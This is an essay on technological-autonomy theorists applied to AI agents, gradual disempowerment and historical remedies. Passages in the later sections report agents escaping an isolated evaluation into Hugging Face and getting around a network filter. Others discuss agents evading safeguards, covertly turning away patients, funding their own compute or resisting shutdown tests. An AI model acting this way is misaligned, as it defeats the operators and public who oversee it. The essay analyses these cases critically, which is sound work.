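People's values have not converged. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries and found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. The gap was widest on questions of tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries changed much more than the rest. Entertainment has also become more varied. In 1954, France had a single, state-owned television channel, while a French teenager today can choose among millions of videos.

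Ellul developed his idea of conditioning when broadcasters sent the same programme to everyone. A feed tailored to each viewer's taste can influence people without making them alike, so greater variety doesn't prove that they have become more independent. AI could also bring back some of the sameness. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike than those of writers who worked alone.

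Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might get richer while losing influence, so prosperity is not evidence against their argument. The gains since 1950 may also be a poor guide to a time when nobody needs workers, although being needed has not always protected them. Maas points out that many early states reduced most of their subjects' freedom and quality of life, and that the damage is visible in records of height and lifespan. Those states depended heavily on their subjects' labour. The large improvements came in the past two centuries, when science had produced better remedies and many workers could strike, vote or leave.

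### How Ellul changed his argument

Ellul later became more cautious in some respects. In *The Technological System* he wrote that the stage of the "technological society" had passed and that technology had become a system. He insisted that this system was not closed and that nobody should treat technologies as human or imagine that they would develop indefinitely. He mentioned Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), in which a computer rules a city, and called its picture of the future a myth that would never come true. His rejection of indefinite development seems inconsistent with his remark in the same book that industry could expect "a theoretically indefinite growth of subsystems".

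Ellul's treatment of centralisation changed more than he seems to have noticed. The Czech philosopher Radovan Richta had argued that modern technology would reduce hierarchy and decentralise work if people let it, but that capitalist and socialist countries alike were forcing it to serve an older kind of industry. Ellul thought Richta naive about power but largely accepted his explanation of why those countries remained industrial.

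The explanation that governments are holding back technology's tendency to spread power makes Ellul's forecast much harder to refute, because it fits whether power spreads or stays concentrated. It also implies that governments can make technology serve their purposes, which is difficult to reconcile with his earlier claim that politics sets no limits to technique.

Ellul also protected the thesis by tracing every rival description of modern society back to technology. When some sociologists spoke of a consumer society, he answered that people consume because of advertising techniques, and that they mostly buy technical objects which mass production has made possible. He dealt similarly with the affluent society, the bureaucratic society and the society of services. Techniques of some kind are present in each case, but under so broad a definition they would be present whatever happened, so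 finding them is no evidence that they are the main cause.

Ellul's last major book on the subject, *The Technological Bluff*, appeared in French in 1988. He used *technologie* to mean the study of technique rather than technique itself, and the bluff of the title consists largely of the promises that experts and advertisers make for each new method. He argued that every technical advance requires some sacrifice, has harmful effects that can't be separated from its good ones, produces effects nobody foresaw, and raises more and greater problems than it solves.

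Almost any invention would fit Ellul's claims that technical progress has drawbacks and unforeseen effects. His claim that it creates greater problems than it solves is easier to disprove, and the ozone case counts against it. Hydrofluorocarbons warm the climate, but the CFCs they replaced warmed it more and also destroyed ozone, so the switch made the problem smaller. Ellul also argued in the book that technical change had become unpredictable. He may have been right, but that would undermine all forecasts, including his own.

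Jacques Ellul did revise his view of small computers in response to events. In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he hoped they might help people decentralise work and power. By 1988 he believed that the chance had passed and that existing institutions had absorbed the new machines. Many people who remember the early internet have since lost similar hopes for it.

AI could disprove one specific claim in Ellul's 1977 book. Ellul described a factory that had become one continuous machine, with information from every stage flowing to a single control room. He wrote that it still could not function without a trained, responsible person who would not strike or commit sabotage, because the damage would be immense. Automation had left such a factory with fewer workers, but each could do more harm by refusing to work. If an AI system could run the control room too, the owners would no longer have to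 worry about workers refusing.

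## Whether AI agents make technological autonomy literal

An AI system that replaced the last worker in Ellul's control room would probably be an agent, a program that can plan a series of steps, use tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and change the plan when a step fails. Ellul often wrote that technique "pursues" its own course, and that would then look less like a figure of speech, because something nonhuman would be choosing what the factory did next.

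Some writers on AI risk think that AI agents make the old thesis that technology is autonomous literally true. Critics answer that people who call AI autonomous are repeating the old mistake of discussing a machine and forgetting who owns it. The two sides often mean different things by "autonomy".

### Autonomous systems and autonomous agents

Autonomy means self-government. Winner recalls that for Kant, an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself rather than laws imposed from outside. Technology ought to be governed from outside, by human will. Under systemic autonomy, human will no longer governs it, and this can happen even if none of the machines can choose anything.

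Agent autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger supplies the destination and the car works out the rest, including how to avoid an accident when there is no time to consult anyone. The paper treats some loss of human control as a tradeoff for this autonomy.

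A system can run without anyone steering it even if it contains no AI agents. Suppose twenty boats, with no machinery more advanced than an engine, fish the same waters, and every captain can see that the catch is falling. A captain who stays in port loses his income while the others take the fish, so they all keep fishing until the fish are gone, though none of them wanted that result.

Winner cites the American bombing of North Vietnam, which involved thousands of people. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence staff had carefully counted the bridges and railway lines destroyed, but had not worked out how this damage affected the enemy's ability or will to fight. The analysts could not tell whether any feasible amount of bombing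 would achieve its aims. The bombing went on for two more years until President Johnson stopped it, so somebody could still control the system, at least enough to end it.

Capable agents can also remain under firm control. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco who had just been struck by another car, and dragged her along the street. About three weeks later, California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi project in December 2024. The cars had made their own split-second decisions in traffic but had no influence over whether the fleet kept running.

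AI agents can make a system harder to steer, for example by replacing people who might have refused an order. They can also make it easier to steer. A minister whose AI officials did exactly what he told them would have more control than the ministers Ellul described, who depended on advisers and clerks with purposes of their own. The state would be less autonomous than before, but most citizens might lose influence. People in general may therefore be losing influence even when somebody controls the technology.

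### What Winner wrote about thinking machines

Winner discusses thinking machines mostly as symbols. In one of his examples, the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer takes control of the American and Soviet defences and locks up its inventor. He thinks the life in such fictional machines is really human life, because people hand over their ability to move, work and think, and then encounter these powers as something foreign. He finds the same idea in Marx, who compared the factory to a mechanical monster but insisted that the capitalist was its master. According to Winner, Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse believed that this master had become redundant, and that a ruling class might benefit from technology but did not control it.

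To illustrate this, Winner tells a story about Edgar Allan Poe seeing a famous chess-playing automaton in 1835. Poe concluded that there must be a man inside because the automaton sometimes lost, and he thought a true machine would always win. There was a man inside, but real machines can lose too, as IBM's computer Deep Blue did in a match against Garry Kasparov in 1996. Winner joked that a modern Poe would probably find no one inside, because a person would only get in the way. That is true of chess programs now, but their owners still decide whether to run them.

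Winner took actual AI research seriously mainly because of its effect on responsibility. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, accepted that reliable computers do only what they are instructed to do, but denied that programmers therefore know everything that will result. A programmer could write a program that evolved in ways the programmer did not understand, and Minsky thought the programmer would then not deserve full credit or responsibility for the results. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as playing draughts well. Winner asked what would happen if the program did something lethal, since the programmer could already use Minsky's argument as an excuse.

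Winner had seen how such excuses worked in large organisations. When the US Army tried Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre at My Lai, his defence presented him as an insignificant part of a vast military machine. His superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner remarked that being close to the killings and being far from them both counted as excuses, so everyone was safe except the victims. If an AI agent did something nobody could have predicted, everyone in the organisation would have another excuse.

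### The maker who ran away

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was Winner's main text on this subject, and he complained that Hollywood had missed its point. In the film version, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake and the creature goes on a rampage. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs from the room. When it comes to his bedside, smiles and tries to speak, he flees again. He makes no arrangements for it and does not meet it again for about two years.

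By then the creature has learned to speak and read, and has found Victor's diary. It argues that a maker owes his creature a place in the world. Victor agrees to build it a female companion. Halfway through the work, he realises that she too will be able to reason, and may refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. He tears her unfinished body apart, and the creature later kills his bride.

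Winner thinks the trouble comes from creating something and then not looking after it. Victor Frankenstein first believes that his invention will be perfect and later that it is a disaster he can do nothing about, and both beliefs excuse him from acting. Winner thinks modern societies treat most of their technology much the same way. People want a device partly so they can stop thinking about the task it performs, and he calls technology a "license to forget".

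This reading makes the creature more innocent than Shelley did. Winner writes that it "unintentionally" causes the death of a young boy. In the novel, it seizes the boy by the throat after learning that he is a Frankenstein, exults over the body, and plants evidence that sends an innocent servant to the gallows. A kinder maker might have prevented this, but by the time Victor hears the creature's case, it has its own plans, and caring for it would no longer be enough to control it. Most of the technology in Winner's book can't make plans, so he had little reason to distinguish neglecting a machine from losing control of an agent. Victor's fear about the second creature is also more reasonable than Winner allows, since Victor couldn't find out in advance what she would want.

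Winner applied the novel to AI in *Frankenstein* (2017), an essay on the website Resilience. He quoted warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and noted that hardly anyone who gave such warnings wanted to halt the research. They usually proposed funding more of it. He also asked why nobody had invited the workers whose jobs were at stake to join the debate. His first complaint is now out of date, because prominent researchers have since called for pauses. Unlike Victor, AI companies also test their models and monitor what they do, though they can still release them too early.

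### Agents as the missing chooser

Every system the earlier critics described included people who could make decisions, so Melman could reply that people are captive only of other people. AI agents weaken his reply because they can make decisions too. And since one AI model can write software, answer customers and approve invoices, a company does not need a new machine for each job. In principle, it could use agents for every office job, including deciding what the other agents should do. Kulveit and colleagues even mention the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

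AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that controlling advanced AI will not be enough unless the AI is also aligned, meaning it aims at what people want from it. Safeguards that work on a system prone to mistakes may fail on one that is looking for a way around them. For example, a bank's checks catch most careless clerks but are less likely to catch one who has studied them.

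However, choosing how to reach a goal is different from choosing the goal. The driverless taxi picks its lane but not its destination. This distinction is harder to draw for broader tasks. If a hospital's managers told an agent to raise the hospital's income, the agent might find that some patients were unprofitable and make it harder for them to book appointments. The managers would have set the goal, but they might never learn that the agent had decided to turn those patients away.

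Agents would provide strong evidence for this view if they kept pursuing a project nobody had given them, across several separate tasks, after their operators tried to stop it. An agent that earned money to pay for its own computing would be a clear example. An agent that broke a rule to finish its assigned task would be weaker evidence, because it would still be pursuing a goal somebody had set.

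### The owners behind the machine

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future.

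Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends largely on time. They distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds. A laboratory might develop a better language model in months, while a software company takes another year to turn it into a tool for checking contracts and law firms take ten more to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, later restated the thesis as a long causal chain between improvements in AI and effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy it. If they are right, regulators, insurers and customers will have many chances to object along the way.

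Self-driving cars fit this account well. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after its fatal crash, and Cruise's taxis disappeared after a crash of their own. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, became the leading American robotaxi company. Competition rewarded the company that controlled its machines better, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish strict oversight. But car crashes are easy to notice. If an AI system wrongly refused one loan application in fifty, the bank's customers and regulators might not notice for years, and a more careful bank would gain no advantage in the meantime.

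Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers in STS and technology assessment, make a related complaint in *AI going rogue?*, their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers compared AI with human minds or imagined it becoming conscious, and one supposed that it would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed the infrastructure AI runs on or the power of the large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how people embed AI in society.

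The evidence from Bareis and colleagues has little bearing on the structural argument, because they searched the databases in September 2024, a few months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. They also excluded work that was not peer-reviewed, although they note that such work dominates the debate. Still, the habit they identified is real, and it can be convenient for owners. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information about fares that its website's chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay. A rule making owners responsible for what their agents do would remove much of the excuse that worried Winner.

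If a few companies kept perfect control of their agents and used them to replace everyone else, however, most people would lose influence even though Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that AI was a tool. Their forecast also has an exception. The newsletter's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a talk, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The speaker adds that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

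Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if organisations could switch off their agents for months at a modest cost, and if closely supervised agents kept winning business from loosely supervised ones.

### Losing influence to obedient machines

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever disobeyed or sought power, because it would be enough for machines to become competitive substitutes for people. They therefore say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not solve the problem.

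Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how easily AI can fill a role. A person needs years to become an expert and nobody can copy her, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing it uses. Today some people refuse to work for industries that do serious social harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that with AI, such an industry would have no trouble finding competent workers.

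Whether people could still supervise so much work depends partly on how rare the serious mistakes are. Suppose a manager's agents make 500,000 decisions a day and she reviews 50 of them, chosen at random, as auditors do. If one decision in ten is wrong, she has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision that day. If one in ten thousand is wrong, her chance is only about 0.5 per cent, although there would be around 50 bad decisions. Random checks can therefore miss rare but serious errors. They can still keep the ordinary work of many obedient agents roughly under control without the manager reading everything, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor as well.

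E. M. Forster saw the importance of substitutes in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which Winner discusses but dates to the late 1920s. People live underground, and a vast Machine supplies everything they need. One of them, Kuno, says that they exist only as the blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". The newer argument depends on the same condition, that the system can work without people. The story resembles that argument but doesn't fully anticipate it, because Forster's people depend on the Machine for comfort and none of them loses a job to a cheaper competitor.

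Kulveit and colleagues' argument would gain support if voters, workers and customers found it harder to change what institutions did where AI agents had replaced many people, even though the agents followed instructions. If people kept their influence in those places, that would count against the argument.

### The evidence from 2026

Agents have become more capable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current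 tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

These figures show what an agent can sometimes finish, but that doesn't mean an employer can safely leave the work to it. If an agent succeeds half the time, someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. Even an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan among others, that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

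Anthropic has published some evidence about what people hand over to AI. A September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, and even a much smaller rise would be very fast by that standard. However, AI is unusually easy to adopt in an AI laboratory, where the staff build the tool and need no regulator's permission to use it on their own code. The figure matters more for the exception to their forecast, because recursive self-improvement would require automating AI research.

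In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is clear evidence that the agents acted autonomously, though not that they had a lasting project of their own. It also counts against the idea that risks arise only when somebody deploys AI, unless running an agent in a test counts as deployment.

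OpenAI's response supports the view that owners still have control. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). By 25 September it had announced a wider pause in training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India (September 2026) traced the wider pause to an agent that had got around a network filter during training, while the Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters (September 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had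 not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Winner tells a story about a ruler who could not do this. On 1 August 1914, hours after ordering mobilisation, Kaiser Wilhelm asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead of west. Moltke told him this was impossible because the plan had taken a year to prepare and nobody could improvise another. The historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source, cites evidence that the army could have turned round. The Kaiser lost control partly because he believed Moltke when he said it was impossible, a mistake that OpenAI's managers did not make.

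But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had acted, and it decided for itself when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume. The pauses therefore show that a company controlled its technology, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the public did. They also came early, when OpenAI could shelve a model that no customer yet depended on. Switching off agents that already ran hospitals, banks and tax offices would do immediate harm.

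Those organisations could find out how much control they still had by switching their agents off for one day each year and recording how much work their staff could do without them. If the staff managed less each year, although no agent had ever refused an instruction, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better explanation. People who think agents make independent choices would have the evidence they now lack if an agent tried to prevent the test.

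## The remedies the critics proposed and what became of them

In 1977, Winner proposed a remedy he called epistemological Luddism, in which people would take a technical system apart to learn what depends on it. Switching off a system for a day to find out who can manage without it resembles this remedy. Ellul and Mumford put more faith in personal restraint, while governments, unions and citizens in several countries tried more practical measures.

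If competition pushes people to adopt technologies they would otherwise resist, a remedy has to change what they gain or lose by adopting them. Information can help people agree on such a change. But a company that learns a race is harmful will still lose customers if it drops out alone.

### Restraint as a matter of conscience

Ellul declined to tell his readers what to do. The Gospel Coalition's *Jacques Ellul the Prophet as Theologian* quotes him refusing to offer "pre-fabricated socio-political solutions" and saying he only wants to help Christians think out their involvement in the modern world for themselves. This fits his sociology, because a programme is a method for getting a result and so would have been another technique.

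In *Theology and Technique* (Ellul, 2024), a book he drafted in the 1970s and never finished, Ellul worked towards an ethic of non-power. Non-power means choosing not to do something one is able to do, so people who are merely weak don't practise it. *Frente a crise ecológica, o desafio do não-poder* (Rognon, 2025) presents Ellul's call for self-limitation as a reply to "Gabor's law", named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, which holds that people will do whatever is technically possible. Ellul thought the capacity to limit oneself gives human beings their dignity. The commandment not to kill is an example, because it requires people to refrain from something they could do.

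It is less clear why anyone who did not share Ellul's faith would accept such limits. Ellul raised this problem himself when he read Carl Amery, a Bavarian environmentalist who wanted people to restrain themselves without counting on God or anybody else to rescue them. Christian Roy, writing in the Ellul Forum (2019), reports that Ellul agreed with Amery's ethic but thought it had "no chance of being born for lack of a positive motivation". Ellul found that motivation in Christian hope. His lifelong friend Bernard Charbonneau, an agnostic, was more sympathetic to Amery and expected people to change course only gradually, after many compromises with large interests and with their own habits.

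Non-power also does nothing to slow competitors. Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* that people who insist on moral means lose to people who accept technical ones, and in his ethic of non-power he held that they should accept that loss. When he wanted to stop a specific project, he turned to ordinary politics. In 1973 he and Charbonneau founded a committee against the French state's plans for large resorts on the Aquitaine coast. The state later scaled its plans down, though the economic slump of the 1970s may have been a bigger reason than the committee's opposition.

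According to Rognon, supporters of "degrowth", who want rich societies to produce and consume less, count Ellul among their main forerunners but usually leave out his theology. In 1983 Ellul compared the economy to a speeding car that stops only when it hits a wall, because the driver ignored a passenger's warnings. No national government has made lower output its aim.

Mumford ended *The Pentagon of Power* by recommending quiet acts of withdrawal, such as slowing down, giving up pointless routines and refusing unnecessary things. He promised that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as people chose to walk out. He also wanted to revive small-scale, democratic technics that craftsmen and local communities could direct.

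Many young Americans left mainstream society in the late 1960s, but most of their communes closed within a few years. Winner observed that these young people had changed their clothes, music and drugs but left the large technical systems as they were, and that managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms and medallions. He was also unconvinced by craftsmanship, Mumford's remedy, because the world that had supported it was gone.

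The Amish have withdrawn much more successfully. Each church district decides together which machines its members may use, and many allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house. There are now about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. Since everyone in a district follows the same rules, no farmer can get ahead of his Amish neighbours by buying a forbidden tractor, and a member who breaks the rules risks exclusion. This changes the incentive to adopt new machines, but only among the Amish. They are also protected by the United States, which has a modern army and whose Supreme Court exempted their children from high school in 1972.

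### Unplugging things to learn from them

Winner thought the proposed remedies, including Ellul's, were trivial compared with the problem. He sketched his own principles: the people who would live with a technology should help plan it, nonexperts should be able to understand it, and it should be easy to change. A technology that made people more dependent should count as inferior. But he admitted these principles sounded utopian. Existing technologies already take up the available space and resources, and he thought nobody knew how to find genuinely different ones.

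He therefore proposed dismantling as a method of inquiry, without smashing machines or endangering lives. A group might agree to give up cars, television or telephones for a while, and treat its members' discomfort as evidence of how they had come to depend on these things. A school or factory could disconnect an important part of its organisation and study the confusion that followed. The participants would then decide whether to restore the old arrangement. The experiment he considered most significant was to stop repairing large systems that were breaking down.

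That last idea conflicts with Winner's promise about safety, since the failing systems he lists include water supplies and sewers. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads epistemological Luddism as a thought experiment, which avoids this problem. But Winner wrote plainly about disconnecting real systems and making them temporarily unworkable.

Nobody set up a programme of such experiments, but one happened by accident in February 1975, when a fire at a telephone exchange cut off telephone service to a large part of Manhattan's East Side for 23 days. Researchers who interviewed residents found that many had felt isolated, though a sizeable minority thought life had been less hectic. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a deliberate experiment with a control group, paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users became slightly happier, saw more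 of their friends and family, and knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the control group.

This is the kind of knowledge Winner wanted, but it isn't always enough to free people. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students would have to be paid about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The same students would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many of them apparently already knew they would be better off without TikTok but had no way to leave together.

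### An office to advise Congress

The US Congress chose a milder remedy in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment. CSRL's fact sheet *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* lists the office's chief duties as identifying the existing or probable impacts of technologies and, where possible, establishing cause and effect. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw its work.

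Winner was sceptical of technology assessment from the start. He thought its practitioners treated technology as a source of side effects, which experts would predict and price so that politicians could share the costs more fairly. In his view, whether people adopt a technology matters much more than how they regulate it afterwards. He suspected new rules would only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on institutions that had already adapted their goals to their machines.

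The office produced between 750 and 800 reports in 23 years. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* notes that every project answered a request from a congressional committee, and that reports only occasionally had a clear effect on what Congress did. The office's defenders credited one report with saving the government enough money to run the office for a century. The office had less effect on President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. In 1988 it warned that the system's software might well fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it. Congress cut Reagan's budget requests, but the programme still spent about $30 billion before the government reorganised it in 1993.

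Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, beginning with Congress itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that closing the office eliminated about 200 jobs and saved $22 million a year, around 1 per cent of spending on the legislative branch. Critics said other bodies could do the same work, and some complained that the reports took too long. Some conservatives still resented the office's studies of missile defence. The office had few supporters outside Washington, so members of Congress could close it without losing votes.

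Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, although its reports were widely respected and several European parliaments had set up similar bodies. Some of its work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by the agency between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the old office produced in a typical year. In 2019 the agency opened a science and technology unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

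The Office of Technology Assessment could tell Congress that a technology was dangerous, but it could not change anyone's competitive position. Even if the office had had a larger budget, companies and foreign governments would have had the same reasons to develop the technology.

### Asking citizens

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in 1985, ran consensus conferences in which ordinary people questioned experts. For each conference it chose about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject. They spent two weekends preparing, decided which questions to ask and helped to choose the experts. They then questioned the experts in public for several days and wrote a report they could all accept. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but could not change its conclusions.

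After the first conference, in 1987, the Danish parliament decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals in its new biotechnology programme. A later panel opposed irradiating food, except for dried spices, and parliament largely agreed. These results count against Ellul's view that technicians leave politicians nothing to decide. They also show that citizens can learn enough to question specialists without the overview that Winner had looked for.

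But the panels could only advise. Parliament changed the incentive when it turned their advice into law or refused funding, but Danish law did not bind researchers in other countries. In 2011 a new Danish government decided to stop funding the board, which continued as a private foundation. By then other countries had copied the conferences, usually without giving them a regular link to parliament.

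### Alternative machines

The economist E. F. Schumacher thought poor countries needed different machines than rich countries did. In *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) he compared technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. Traditional tools might cost £1 and a modern factory £1,000, so a poor country could afford modern equipment for only a few people while the rest stayed unemployed. Schumacher proposed an intermediate technology at around £100, which would be far more productive than traditional tools but cheap enough for large numbers of workers and simple enough to repair locally.

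His ideas inspired the appropriate-technology movement. Engineers and volunteers designed stoves, small wind turbines and hand pumps, and one Indian pump has supplied water to millions of people. Rich countries took an interest after the oil crisis of 1973. California opened an Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976, and President Carter had solar water heaters installed on the White House roof in 1979. Oil prices then fell. A new governor closed the California office in 1983, federal tax credits for home solar equipment expired at the end of 1985, and Reagan's staff took the heaters down in 1986.

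In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner criticised the movement for assuming that people would adopt a better machine once they had seen it work, and for paying too little attention to the companies and agencies that controlled energy. The later history of solar power supports him. In 2000 a German law guaranteed a high price to anyone who produced solar electricity. Demand grew, Chinese factories began mass-producing panels, and their prices fell by around 90 per cent in the 2010s. The law changed what people could earn from solar panels, which twenty years of demonstrations had not done. But many of the new panels are in solar farms owned by large companies, so the energy industry absorbed the technology without the local control that many in the movement had wanted.

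Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, wanted to change what their employer produced. About half of its output was military, and the company was cutting jobs. In 1974 the industry minister, Tony Benn, suggested that the union representatives draw up their own plan. They wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions, received only a handful of useful replies, and then asked their fellow workers for ideas. The plan they published in January 1976 proposed about 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, a hybrid car engine and a bus that could run on rails.

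Management rejected the plan and said that Lucas would stick to aerospace. The government expressed sympathy but did not order any of the products. In 1981 the company dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer who had helped lead the campaign. London's city government then hired him to support similar projects, but Margaret Thatcher's government abolished it in 1986.

The Lucas Plan failed because the workers had no legal say in what the company made and could not offer its owners a better return. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars later became large industries, but other companies needed decades and a lot of public money to make them profitable. Managers who doubted in 1976 that an aircraft company could profit from them may have been right. For the plan to succeed, the government would have had to order these products, as the Ministry of Defence ordered aircraft.

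Scandinavian unions had more power and achieved more. From 1970 the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to study how new computer systems would affect its members. In 1975 unions and employers signed a national agreement that gave workers a right to information about planned systems, in language nonspecialists could understand, and let them elect representatives to deal with those systems. This changed employers' incentives, because an employer who refused would break an agreement that also bound competing firms in Norway. Workers could negotiate over new systems but had no right to block them.

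In a later project, UTOPIA (1981 to 1985), Swedish and Danish researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers tried their ideas on cardboard mock-ups before anyone wrote software. The system was tested at a Stockholm newspaper but never sold well. Desktop publishing soon let journalists and designers lay out pages themselves, and many of the typographers' jobs disappeared.

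Companies have since adopted the methods of participatory design but largely dropped the bargaining with workers. They now normally test a mock-up on users before building a product, because usable products sell better. But a clerk may help improve the software that will replace her without having any say in whether her employer buys it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why reformers of technology so often seem to act at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

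David Collingridge used lead in petrol to show how a technology can become hard to change before its harms are well understood. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. Some doctors objected at once, but they could not prove that small amounts harmed the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much better, but engines and refineries had been built around leaded fuel. The United States needed more than twenty years to get rid of it in ordinary cars. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

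Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be mistakes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is close to Winner's principle that technologies should be easy to change. But a company that keeps its options open may be at a disadvantage against its rivals. For example, a bank that keeps enough staff to run without its AI system pays for a safeguard that a competitor can do without.

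The dilemma helps explain the record of these institutions. The Office of Technology Assessment worked to fill gaps in knowledge but had no power to act on what it learned. The Norwegian unions gained some power early, before they could know that personal computers would arrive within a few years. For AI, people may need to secure power before they have the knowledge, because bargaining will be harder once employers and governments no longer need their work.

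### Which AI proposals repeat earlier ones

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest four kinds of work instead, and most of it has a precedent.

| Proposal | Closest earlier attempt | Effect on the incentive to replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of national output | Office of Technology Assessment | None by itself, though it could tell governments when to act |
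| Limit AI influence with compulsory human oversight, taxes and restrictions on what AI systems may own | The ozone treaty and Norway's 1975 agreement | Changes it wherever governments can enforce the rules |
| Strengthen human influence through better democratic procedures, understandable AI outputs and AI delegates | Consensus conferences and Winner's principle of intelligibility; the delegates are new | Little, unless it helps people to win binding rules |
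| Align whole systems of people, institutions and AI | General systems theory, which never gave anyone the overview its founders hoped for | Unknown, because nobody has a design |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that are more specific than most technology assessment. They want statisticians to count AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money the systems spend without supervision. A legislature could attach consequences to these figures in advance, for example by passing a law now that automatically raises a tax on AI revenue when labour's share of income falls below a set level. Voters would then be using the power they have today to deal with a problem they can't yet measure. Companies would have a reason to manipulate the figures, and a later legislature could repeal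 the law, so the law would reduce the Collingridge dilemma without removing it.

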